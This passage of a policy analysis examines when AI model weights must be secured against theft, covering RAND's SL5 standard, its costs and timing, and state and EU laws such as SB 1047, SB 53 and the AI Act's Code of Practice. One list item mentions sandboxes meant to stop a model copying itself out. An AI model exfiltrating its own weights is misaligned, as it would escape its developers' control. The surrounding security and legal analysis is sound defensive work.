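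The enclave also limits where a company can train. Enclaves at different sites cannot have a direct network link, so large amounts of data have to be moved between them on encrypted disks. Training a model across several sites could become impossible or require very different methods. The draft gives one speculative example of such a method, reinforcement learning in which each site sends its updates to the others by disk once a day.

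#### What the draft implies about triggers

A release trigger would make little sense for this standard. SL5 in this form protects a model during training and internal use. The protected network allows no outside connections, so a developer that wants to sell the model online has to put a copy somewhere less secure. RAND's version of SL5 was more flexible about customer use, but RAND too acknowledged that the necessary technology needed more research.

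The draft does not set an earlier trigger either. It covers models that pass capability thresholds, which each organisation sets for itself. On a strict reading, it requires no protection for a model still in training until the model passes one. The developer could then move the training run into an enclave, but only if the enclave already had enough chips to continue it. Starting the run in the enclave would be much easier, but the developer would have to forecast whether the model will pass a threshold.

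### The cost of being ready and the cost of operating

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme of perhaps two to three years to give the United States the ability to protect AI systems at SL5. He wants companies and the government to develop the tools to adopt SL5 quickly if it becomes necessary, but he does not ask companies to operate at SL5 immediately. In his view, being able to adopt SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress.

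This distinction separates costs that people often combine:

| | Being able to switch SL5 on | Operating at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded sites with enough power and chips | All access from inside shielded rooms; each enclave at one site |
| Hardware | Years of work with chipmakers on new security features | Only chips with those features; inspection of components |
| Staff | Background checks; a team that looks for insider threats | Escorts, two-person work, restrictions on travel and outside jobs |
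| Research | Software that lets people work without copying weights | Testing and approval of code; limits on output |

Nevo is mostly right that preparation does less harm to research. A team can fine-tune a model in the usual way while builders work on a secure site elsewhere. But preparation takes engineers' time, and some of it has to happen on a chipmaker's schedule because security features have to be designed into a chip before production. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some protections, and that commercial products generally do not claim to withstand physical attack. An AI company cannot fix these limitations after the chips arrive.

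Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities under a joint public-private programme would cost tens of billions of dollars, but does not break the figure down. The estimate excludes the annual cost of running the sites and the research that companies would lose. The draft standard gives no cost figures.

Companies' own figures are only partly comparable, because none of them measures the cost of SL4 or SL5. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff for ASL-3, which is aimed at weaker attackers, and OpenAI's computing overhead of roughly 20% was for monitoring its own models.

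Lost productivity may be harder to accept than the cost of the buildings. Thiergart argued in 2025 that strictly dividing information between teams, which is normal in US government security, would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. Government clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Moving the best engineers to a remote secure site would be extremely hard because they do not want to go. The draft standard includes private clearances and secure rooms in cities such as San Francisco to try to avoid these problems, but it leaves open whether private background checks can be good enough without government help.

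#### Why the cheaper option does not cover training

Nevo proposes small pilot sites before full-scale construction. They would test the technology and run models for government users, and in an emergency they could house a model whose developer discovers after training that it is critical. They would support inference (running a finished model) but not pretraining.

A pilot site could be very useful in a case like Astra, where the developer found a dangerous ability in a model that was already running. But it would not protect checkpoints saved before the model was moved there, and the developer could not train its next model at the site. Protecting a large model at SL5 from the first day of pretraining requires the full-scale facility. A law that requires protection during training therefore requires a far larger investment than one that requires a secure place for finished models.

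### When the building takes longer than the training

Suppose a four-month pretraining run produces its first dangerous checkpoint after two months. The latest safe start for the security work is the date of that checkpoint minus the time the work takes. The figures below are hypothetical except for six months, which is the SL5 Task Force's target for switching on a system that a company has already prepared.

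| Work still to do | Time it takes | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| Build SL5 from the beginning | 24 months | 22 months before the run |
| Switch on SL5 after preparing it | 6 months | 4 months before the run |
| Move the weights into an isolated store that is ready | 2 weeks | 6 weeks into the run |

A test during the run can give enough warning only in the last case, and only if it detects the ability at least two weeks early. In the first case, the developer has to start building the security measures before it has designed the model, and perhaps before it has trained the model's predecessor. Even a company that has fully prepared SL5 cannot wait for a test, because switching SL5 on takes longer than the whole run.

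Twenty-four months is also optimistic. The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and aims for 2028 or 2029, a timeline of roughly three years or more.

If the developer waits for a test result, it discovers the danger after two months and then has to pause for two years or continue with weaker security. A two-year pause would probably erase any lead it had, and Anthropic withdrew its promise of unconditional pauses partly because rivals would carry on. If measured capability triggers the requirement for the slowest measures, companies will therefore have strong reasons to abandon that requirement when the security is needed.

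The obvious solution is to use two triggers. A forecast would start construction, chip development and staff checks. A later event, such as a shorter-range forecast or a test result with a wide safety margin, would require the company to operate at the higher level. False alarms are acceptable for the first trigger because they mostly cost money. The second can be based on better evidence, but it must come early enough to leave time to switch the system on.

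The first forecast will be rough. The two estimates of algorithmic progress quoted earlier, 2.1-fold and 2.83-fold a year, imply that efficiency will grow 3.9-fold or 6.7-fold over 22 months. The developer also has to guess how many chips it will have by then and what a model of that size will be able to do.

### If the forecast is wrong

The main objection to building the security early is that the company may spend billions on security it turns out not to need. AI progress could slow, or the dangerous ability could appear years later than expected, in a model that needs different chips and buildings.

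Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the cost of being unprepared as well as on the forecast. Suppose preparation costs $2 billion, and that being unprepared when SL5 becomes necessary would cost $20 billion in delays and harm from theft. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 10%:

$2 billion ÷ $20 billion = 0.10

A developer can therefore think SL5 will probably prove unnecessary and still have good reason to prepare. But the company would bear only part of the $20 billion. If its share is $5 billion, the same calculation gives a break-even probability of 40%. A company that puts the chance at 25% would rationally do nothing, although society would benefit if it prepared. Nevo makes the same argument without the numbers, and adds that a company investing heavily in security alone falls behind its competitors. This supports public funding or a legal duty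 more than reliance on each company's forecast.

Preparation also has some value if the forecast is wrong. Secure sites can host sensitive government work, as Nevo suggests for the pilots, and better chip security also helps against weaker attackers. A company can reduce the waste further by starting with construction, chips and staff checks, because more capable AI may soon speed up the software work but will help less with the rest.

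A harder objection is that SL5 may not work even if a developer builds it on time. RAND's experts did not agree that any defence could seriously hinder the strongest states, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that current methods cannot reliably detect malicious data that sophisticated attackers plant. Thiergart answered in 2025 that good defences would at least make attacks much more expensive. That is a reasonable argument for the work, but it is weaker than a claim that the weights will be safe, and a developer should not train a model that is acceptable only if nobody can steal it.

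### Slower safety research

Strong weight security could also slow safety research. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, so they need direct access to the weights. Under the draft standard, they would have to work inside an enclave, without interactive coding. If each small change depended on the last and took two hours to test, sign and run, a researcher who now tries 20 in an eight-hour day might manage four.

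Outside testers could not connect to the network from their own offices. For direct access, they would have to visit a shielded room, with an escort unless they had the highest clearance. Independent testing might therefore become less frequent just as models became more dangerous.

Researchers can reduce the problem by developing their methods on weaker models, which the draft allows outside the enclaves, and taking only finished code inside. But safety researchers most need to study the most capable models, which may behave in ways that weaker ones do not. The standard does not prevent companies from giving safety researchers priority for code approval. However, the draft lists as an open question whether its strictest controls on code can support interpretability and fine-tuning at all.

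Strong security also benefits safety research, because a developer whose lead is safe from theft can spend a few months of that lead studying a model. Even if security slows each experiment, it may leave more time for experiments overall.

### When ideas leak and the weights do not

A thief can also steal the knowledge of how to train a good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A new training technique may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a limit on data leaving the building won't stop an employee who remembers the idea. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

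These ideas can be worth years of progress. Suppose algorithms become 2.83 times as efficient each year, the higher of the two estimates above, and a leading developer spends $400 million on a run. A rival whose methods are two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power, costing $3.2 billion, to match it. If the rival steals the newer methods, the cost falls to $400 million.

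Securing the weights is worthwhile even though people can leave with the ideas in their heads, largely because stolen ideas are much harder to use. In the example, someone who steals the ideas still needs $400 million, a large supply of chips, training data, and several months, while someone who steals the weights can use the model almost immediately without any of these. RAND focused on weights in 2024 partly because they are easier to protect, since the files are huge and few people need to read them directly. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, so protecting the weights protects some of the ideas too.

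Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain these ideas and propose five security levels for protecting the ideas, which build on the levels for weights. The most important principle is to divide information so that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. The first two levels mostly require good security habits, and the third adds formal rules about who may know what and checks for insider threats. All three seem compatible with running an ordinary company. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

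At those top levels, protecting ideas probably reduces productivity more than protecting weights does, because it restricts conversations and documents throughout the working day. A company may choose a different level for each. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might choose the fourth level for weights and the second for ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

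A model's weights and the ideas behind them need protection at different times. Researchers usually test a technique on small models before using it in a large run, so the ideas exist before the large model's weights do. Security requirements that take effect when the large run starts can therefore come months too late to protect the ideas, even if they come early enough to protect the weights.

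## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have weight security in place before starting a large training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that cover unreleased weights, but these mostly require large developers to publish their own security plans and follow them.

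### What SB 1047 required before training

Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote the bill. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to do three main things before it began to train a "covered model":

- protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, with administrative, technical and physical measures
- be able to shut down promptly the training run, the model and every copy under its control
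- write and carry out a safety and security protocol, including how it would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown

The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions if necessary, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

The bill required security measures to be "reasonable" and "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". It explicitly included the risk from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers who establish themselves inside an organisation's systems. State hacking groups are the usual example. The bill did not list measures or specify a security level such as SL3.

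A second set of duties applied before the developer offered the model to the public or used it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and it could not use or release the model if the risk remained unreasonable. Ordinary internal deployment therefore triggered these duties, even if the company never sold the model.

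The bill separated security from other safeguards, much as Anthropic's first policy had a year earlier, but it lacked that policy's automatic pause. A developer whose model failed the assessment could in principle keep training it, unless the developer's own protocol required a shutdown.

### How a developer would know it was covered

Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The 10²⁶ figure is the total number of operations, although Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, gives it as operations per second. The blog traces the figure to a 2023 White House order on AI and explains that the cost test was meant to exclude small companies.

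Both figures are available before the run. Suppose a developer plans to train on 50,000 chips for 80 days. Each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

operations = 50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 6,912,000 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶

cost = 50,000 × 1,920 hours × $2 = $192 million

The planned run meets both thresholds, so the protections must be working on the first day, even though the model does not pass 10²⁶ operations until day 58. The security duty applies whether or not anyone tests what the model can do. If chip rental fell to $1 an hour, however, the same run would cost $96 million and the bill would not cover it.

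A developer could also plan to stop a run just below 10²⁶, then decide to continue, and so should have had the protections before it began. Anyone planning a run near the threshold would have been wise to comply anyway.

The bill required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model before the customer used enough computing power to do so. This gave outsiders a way to notice a large training run in advance. The bill defined a large cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, the smallest such cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days.

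### Reporting theft, and the penalties

A developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any theft, unauthorised access or escape of a covered model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe it had happened. The duty applied even if nobody had been hurt and the model was not on sale.

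Fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $19.2 million and $57.6 million in the example above. A court could impose them only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that trained a model with weak security would therefore probably have paid no fine if no such harm or imminent threat resulted.

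Under the final text, the Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to improve its security, even if no harm had occurred. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, describes court orders as available only after harm or in response to an imminent risk. The final bill would have let the state act during a badly protected training run. It also required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, which might have revealed such a run.

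### The arguments over the pre-training duty

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Its official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Several trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, lobbied against it.

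#### The burden on developers

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". The requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the risk assessments broadly matched what leading developers already claimed to do. The bill did not create a licence for training, and most start-ups would stay far below that threshold.

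This answer is convincing if "reasonable" security means roughly what a well-run technology company already has. It would be less convincing if a court decided that resisting state hackers required SL4 or SL5, which could cost far more than the training run. The bill left that possibility open because it named advanced attackers but didn't specify how well a developer had to resist them.

The early deadline adds the cost of idle chips if the security isn't ready in time. Leaving the 50,000 chips in the example unused would waste $2.4 million a day, or $72 million over 30 days. But a company arranging to rent that many chips knows months ahead that it will pass the threshold, so it can start on the security while it arranges the rental.

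#### Open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so requiring them to do so would have made open publication of covered models impossible. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation sympathetic to the bill, states that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Someone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a model had no duties as a developer under the bill.

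The security duty also did not stop a developer from publishing its weights later. It protected the weights while they were still private, which gave the developer time to find out whether publication was safe. Open-weight developers faced a harder requirement at release: they had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm. Because other people can remove a model's trained refusals, this requirement could have been difficult to meet for a very capable model. It would be equally difficult whether the security duty began before training or on the day of release.

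#### What counts as reasonable

The bill's supporters defended the flexible wording. According to the summary, "reasonable care" is a very common legal standard that developers already owe under ordinary negligence law. Each developer could choose its own security measures, so the law would not lock in techniques that soon went out of date. Legislators had also softened the text. The June version required a protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model, while the final version required reasonable care to avoid producing one.

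The early date makes the weight security standard harder to apply. The protections had to match the model's risks, which the developer could only forecast when training began, but a court judging the case after a theft would know how the model turned out. Annual reviews would have allowed some correction, but perhaps not within a single training run.

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This would help a developer decide what to do before training, but it could keep everyone's security low, as could Google DeepMind's comparison with other companies. The bill partly addressed this by requiring the state's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance by 2027, which developers would have had to consider.

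### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom did not object to the pre-training date. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences. His objections were to the way the bill chose which models to regulate:

1. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. The public could get a false sense of security.
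2. It ignored how people used a model, for example whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.
3. It was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

None of these is directly about timing, but the second affects it. When training begins, a developer often does not know who will use the model or for what. If a law applies only to certain intended uses, the duty will tend to begin when the developer plans or releases a product. That may suit a rule about automated medical or lending decisions, but it does not suit a rule about theft, because the thief decides what to do with the stolen copy. The same model is equally useful to a weapons programme whether its owner uses it only to summarise documents or runs it in a laboratory.

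The complaint about vague standards had more to do with timing, because uncertainty is greatest before the model exists. The complaint about burden did too, to the extent that it was about delays to training. The disputes about open weights and small models would have arisen even if the requirements had applied only at release.

Supporters of the bill disputed Newsom's reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi replies that the bill mostly required companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This fairly describes much of the bill but understates the security duty, which required actual protections. California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto*, an anonymous advocacy page, argues that the right response to the danger from small models was to pass the bill and widen it later.

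Regulators could not have widened the bill very far without new legislation. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing threshold every year, but it could not lower the $100 million cost threshold. A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so no revision of the computing threshold would have brought in a specialised model for designing viruses that cost $5 million to train. Newsom was right about this gap, although his veto left large models uncovered too.

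### Computing power as a legal trigger

A computing threshold is useful mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without examining the model. A company that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations also cannot avoid the duty by testing late or badly. The EU also uses computing power to identify the models it regulates most strictly.

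The threshold's weakness is that computing power is only loosely related to danger, and the relationship changes over time. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need about 1.2 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, according to the two estimates of algorithmic progress quoted earlier. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model without triggering the law's requirements. An inefficient training run above the threshold might also produce a harmless model that the law requires the developer to secure.

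Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error because it leaves the model's weights exposed. Guarding a harmless model wastes money, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing can usually afford basic protections. A legislator could keep the computing threshold for large runs and add a second trigger for smaller models that do badly in tests or train on especially dangerous data. Newsom's point about specialised models supports adding the second trigger, but it is a poor argument for having no threshold.

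A single threshold also cannot determine how much security a model needs. A compute threshold might justify ordinary protections against criminals from the first day of a training run, but it would be a weak basis for requiring every company above it to build SL5 security, because it is based only on scale.

### SB 53: a plan the developer must follow

After the veto, Newsom worked with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on a new approach. Their report strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

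*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops its cost test. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with that much computing power, or has started training one and intends to use that much. The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with almost no revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without having those duties, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it because of what it spent.

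SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This security requirement therefore applies before release and covers theft by employees. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from developing and storing a model.

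But SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. Each developer decides in its own framework how and when to secure its weights, and the law then requires it to follow that framework. A developer that commits to encrypting every checkpoint from the first day of training breaks the law if it fails to do so. One that commits to stronger security only after a test shows a dangerous ability can lawfully wait until then.

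This still improves on a voluntary policy, because a company that breaks its published promise can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies covered, far below what SB 1047 could have imposed on the training run in the example. A developer can also change its promise without anyone's permission, though if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. To avoid penalties, a cautious legal department may promise less.

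A narrow reading of the definitions could create another gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model weight as a number inside a frontier model. In the earlier example, the checkpoint from day 30 is the product of only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company might argue that its framework's weight-security measures need not cover checkpoints until day 58. The framework should probably be read to cover the whole run, since the law applies to developers who have started training and intend to pass the threshold. A future amendment could settle the matter by explicitly including checkpoints.

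SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 on reporting theft. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under this provision until someone was hurt, which is too late to help officials prevent the first injury. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days.

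By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Its aims include letting developers know before training whether the law applies to them, keeping that decision simple, and letting outsiders verify it. These are the main practical advantages of a computing threshold. The department must also keep the definition focused on frontier models, which may mean raising the threshold as the best models grow. SB 1047 would have updated its threshold to cover models that posed a significant risk, which could have meant lowering it as algorithms improved.

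### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The original bill used both 10²⁶ operations and a $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

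The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeats California's item on unreleased weights almost word for word. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording could produce more informative frameworks, though the state also lets companies redact details to protect their cybersecurity. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, but a theft of weights still counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

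Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed act includes the item on unreleased weights.

Sources disagree about when that item takes effect. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, reads the act as requiring safeguards for weights from 1 January 2027, when the whole act takes effect. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, delays the framework duty until 1 January 2028, and Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a vendor's guide to the law, gives the same date. The earlier version's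 wording also supports a weaker reading than Nee's, since it requires a framework that covers weight security but sets no standard for the security itself.

| Law | Unreleased weights | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Have reasonable protections in place | Before training a covered model |
| California SB 53 | Covered by name | Publish a security plan and follow it | Since 1 January 2026 |
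| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Covered by name | Publish a detailed security plan and follow it | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covered by name | Publish a security plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit | Apparently from 1 January 2028 |

The three enacted laws make the framework a standing duty of the company rather than a step in developing each model, so an established developer should already have one when it begins a new training run. Releasing a model triggers a separate duty to publish a report on it, including summaries of its risk assessments, but the duty to have a security plan applies before release.

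The Illinois audit could make these plans more meaningful by revealing when a company promised to protect its checkpoints and did not. In the earlier version of the bill, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, describes any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. But the auditor compares the company with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. A yearly audit may also come months after a training run ends.

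New York and Illinois have one duty that applies before a model is complete. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. In New York, the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not how it protects its weights. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement still shows that a state can attach a legal condition to development. A future legislature could require the statement to include a description of the security at the training site, or an auditor's confirmation that the security is ready.

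### Proposals for stronger state rules

Two New York bills introduced in May 2026 would strengthen the existing frameworks. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would have the state adopt minimum standards for them by July 2028. This would address the largest weakness of the current laws, which is that a company can satisfy them by promising very little. Regulators could presumably use these standards to require a certain level of security from the first day of training, but the bill does not require them to. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would have an outside verifier check each year whether a company had followed its framework, and verifiers would need state accreditation from 2029.

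On 18 November 2026, California published broad recommendations for new AI safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. A bill based on them would have to specify when the security standards begin to apply. California also has a reason to move quickly, because a proposal in Congress would bring the frontier safety laws of all three states under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

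## The EU AI Act and US federal proposals

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them from theft. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty begins when training starts or only when the model goes on sale. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required the government to collect reports on weight security during training, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

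### Which models count, and when the developer must notify the Commission

The Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This partly fills the gap that Newsom identified in SB 1047, though a narrow tool for designing viruses might not count as general-purpose.

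Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Recital 112 explains why the second date is practical: developers allocate their chips in advance, so they know before training ends whether a run will pass the threshold. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but creates no duties.)

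The hypothetical 80-day run from the California example performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it passes the EU threshold in the first week:

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

A developer that settles its plans two months before the run knows at that point that total compute will be about 14 times the threshold, so its notification is due more than six weeks before training starts. If the two weeks began only when the run crossed the threshold, the notification would not be due until about day 20 of training.

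The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Notification gives officials early warning of a large training run but does not itself make the weights more secure.

### From "adequate" security to the model's lifecycle

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify which attackers the provider must protect against, what measures to take or when protection must start. It also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, as well as its sale or use.

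Recital 115 lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. It calls for this protection, "if appropriate", "along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Freshfields reads Recitals 114 and 115 as requiring both risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 to clarify when and how companies must comply, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, say a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". If they are read together with recital 115, the security duty would begin when that run starts and cover every checkpoint from it.

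Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that everything the original developer later does to a model, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. If a company releases a model in March and spends the summer on further reinforcement learning from the same base, the unreleased summer checkpoints are versions of a model already on the market, so the company must protect them even if the duty begins only at release. This coverage matters because much recent progress has come from post-training. A new pretraining run, however, creates a new model, so the dispute over when the duty begins concerns the checkpoints from that run.

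### What the Code of Practice requires

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to give companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's company, which she calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

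According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the safety and security chapter requires protection against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's lifecycle. Each developer first writes a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' current and anticipated capabilities. xAI's "Security Goal" takes its name from this requirement.

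The Code therefore requires protection from states only if the developer expects states to attack. A leading developer should easily conclude that they will, but the Code leaves that judgment to the company. The Code is also loose about insiders. Anthropic signed it after excluding employees with standing access from its ASL-3 standard, and the two documents are consistent only if a company may choose which insiders its security goal covers.

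The developer must then put protections in place to meet the goal. For unreleased weights, the Code's list includes:

- a register of every device and location that stores them
- alerts when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage
- strong encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only in temporary memory
- access only for the people and software that need it, with a review at least every six months
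- security reviews of software that can reach the weights, and hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output
- background checks on people with access, and sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out

A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The list does not correspond to a RAND level. The register and restricted interfaces resemble SL3, and the Code also mentions confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4. Nothing in the list approaches an isolated SL5 network.

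#### Protection that grows with the model

The Code permits developers to introduce these measures in stages as the model's capabilities increase over its lifecycle. The duty begins with the training run, but its strictness depends on what the model can do or what the developer expects it to do. This answers the objection that an early duty wastes money on harmless models.

Staging works for quick measures, such as shortening the list of people with access, but not for hardware and buildings that take longer to prepare than a training run lasts. The Security Goal helps because it accounts for expected capabilities, but a company that forecasts them too low can still start preparing too late.

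The Code puts some of the burden of uncertainty on the developer. In the chapter's preamble, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. This resembles Anthropic's old principle that a threshold counts as passed until someone rules it out.

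Models less capable than at least one openly downloadable model are exempt from the security commitment. This spares developers behind the frontier most of the unnecessary security work, and the exemption covers more models as open models improve. Developers must protect all other models until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A company that cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would still have to protect the weights it keeps.

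The Code's reporting requirements are also stronger than those in the American state laws. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has died or been injured.

### The case that nothing binds before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Under Recital 97, the obligations on general-purpose models should apply once the models are "placed on the market". On this reading, the Act's duties begin at release, and a developer whose weights were stolen halfway through pretraining would not have breached any of them.

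There are good arguments that the Act does cover models still in development. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Article 55 refers to risks from development. Article 52 requires notification when a developer learns that a model will pass the threshold, which would make little sense if the Act applied only to finished models.

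The narrow reading probably fits the text better. Article 2(8) is binding, while the phrase about the entire lifecycle appears in a recital and the starting point comes from guidelines, neither of which can override an article. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the articles mean. The notification rule is the best evidence for an early starting point, but a legislature might reasonably want to know about a training run without regulating it.

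Most of these provisions fit a middle reading, under which the Commission could wait until a model goes on sale in the EU, then ask how the developer protected it throughout its lifecycle and penalise failures during training. A company that plans to sell in Europe would then have a reason to secure its weights from the start of training, even though no official could enforce the duty at that point. This reading does not cover models that never go on sale, including those a company keeps for its own research. It also leaves open whether a court would accept a fine for conduct that Article 2(8) seemed to exclude at the time.

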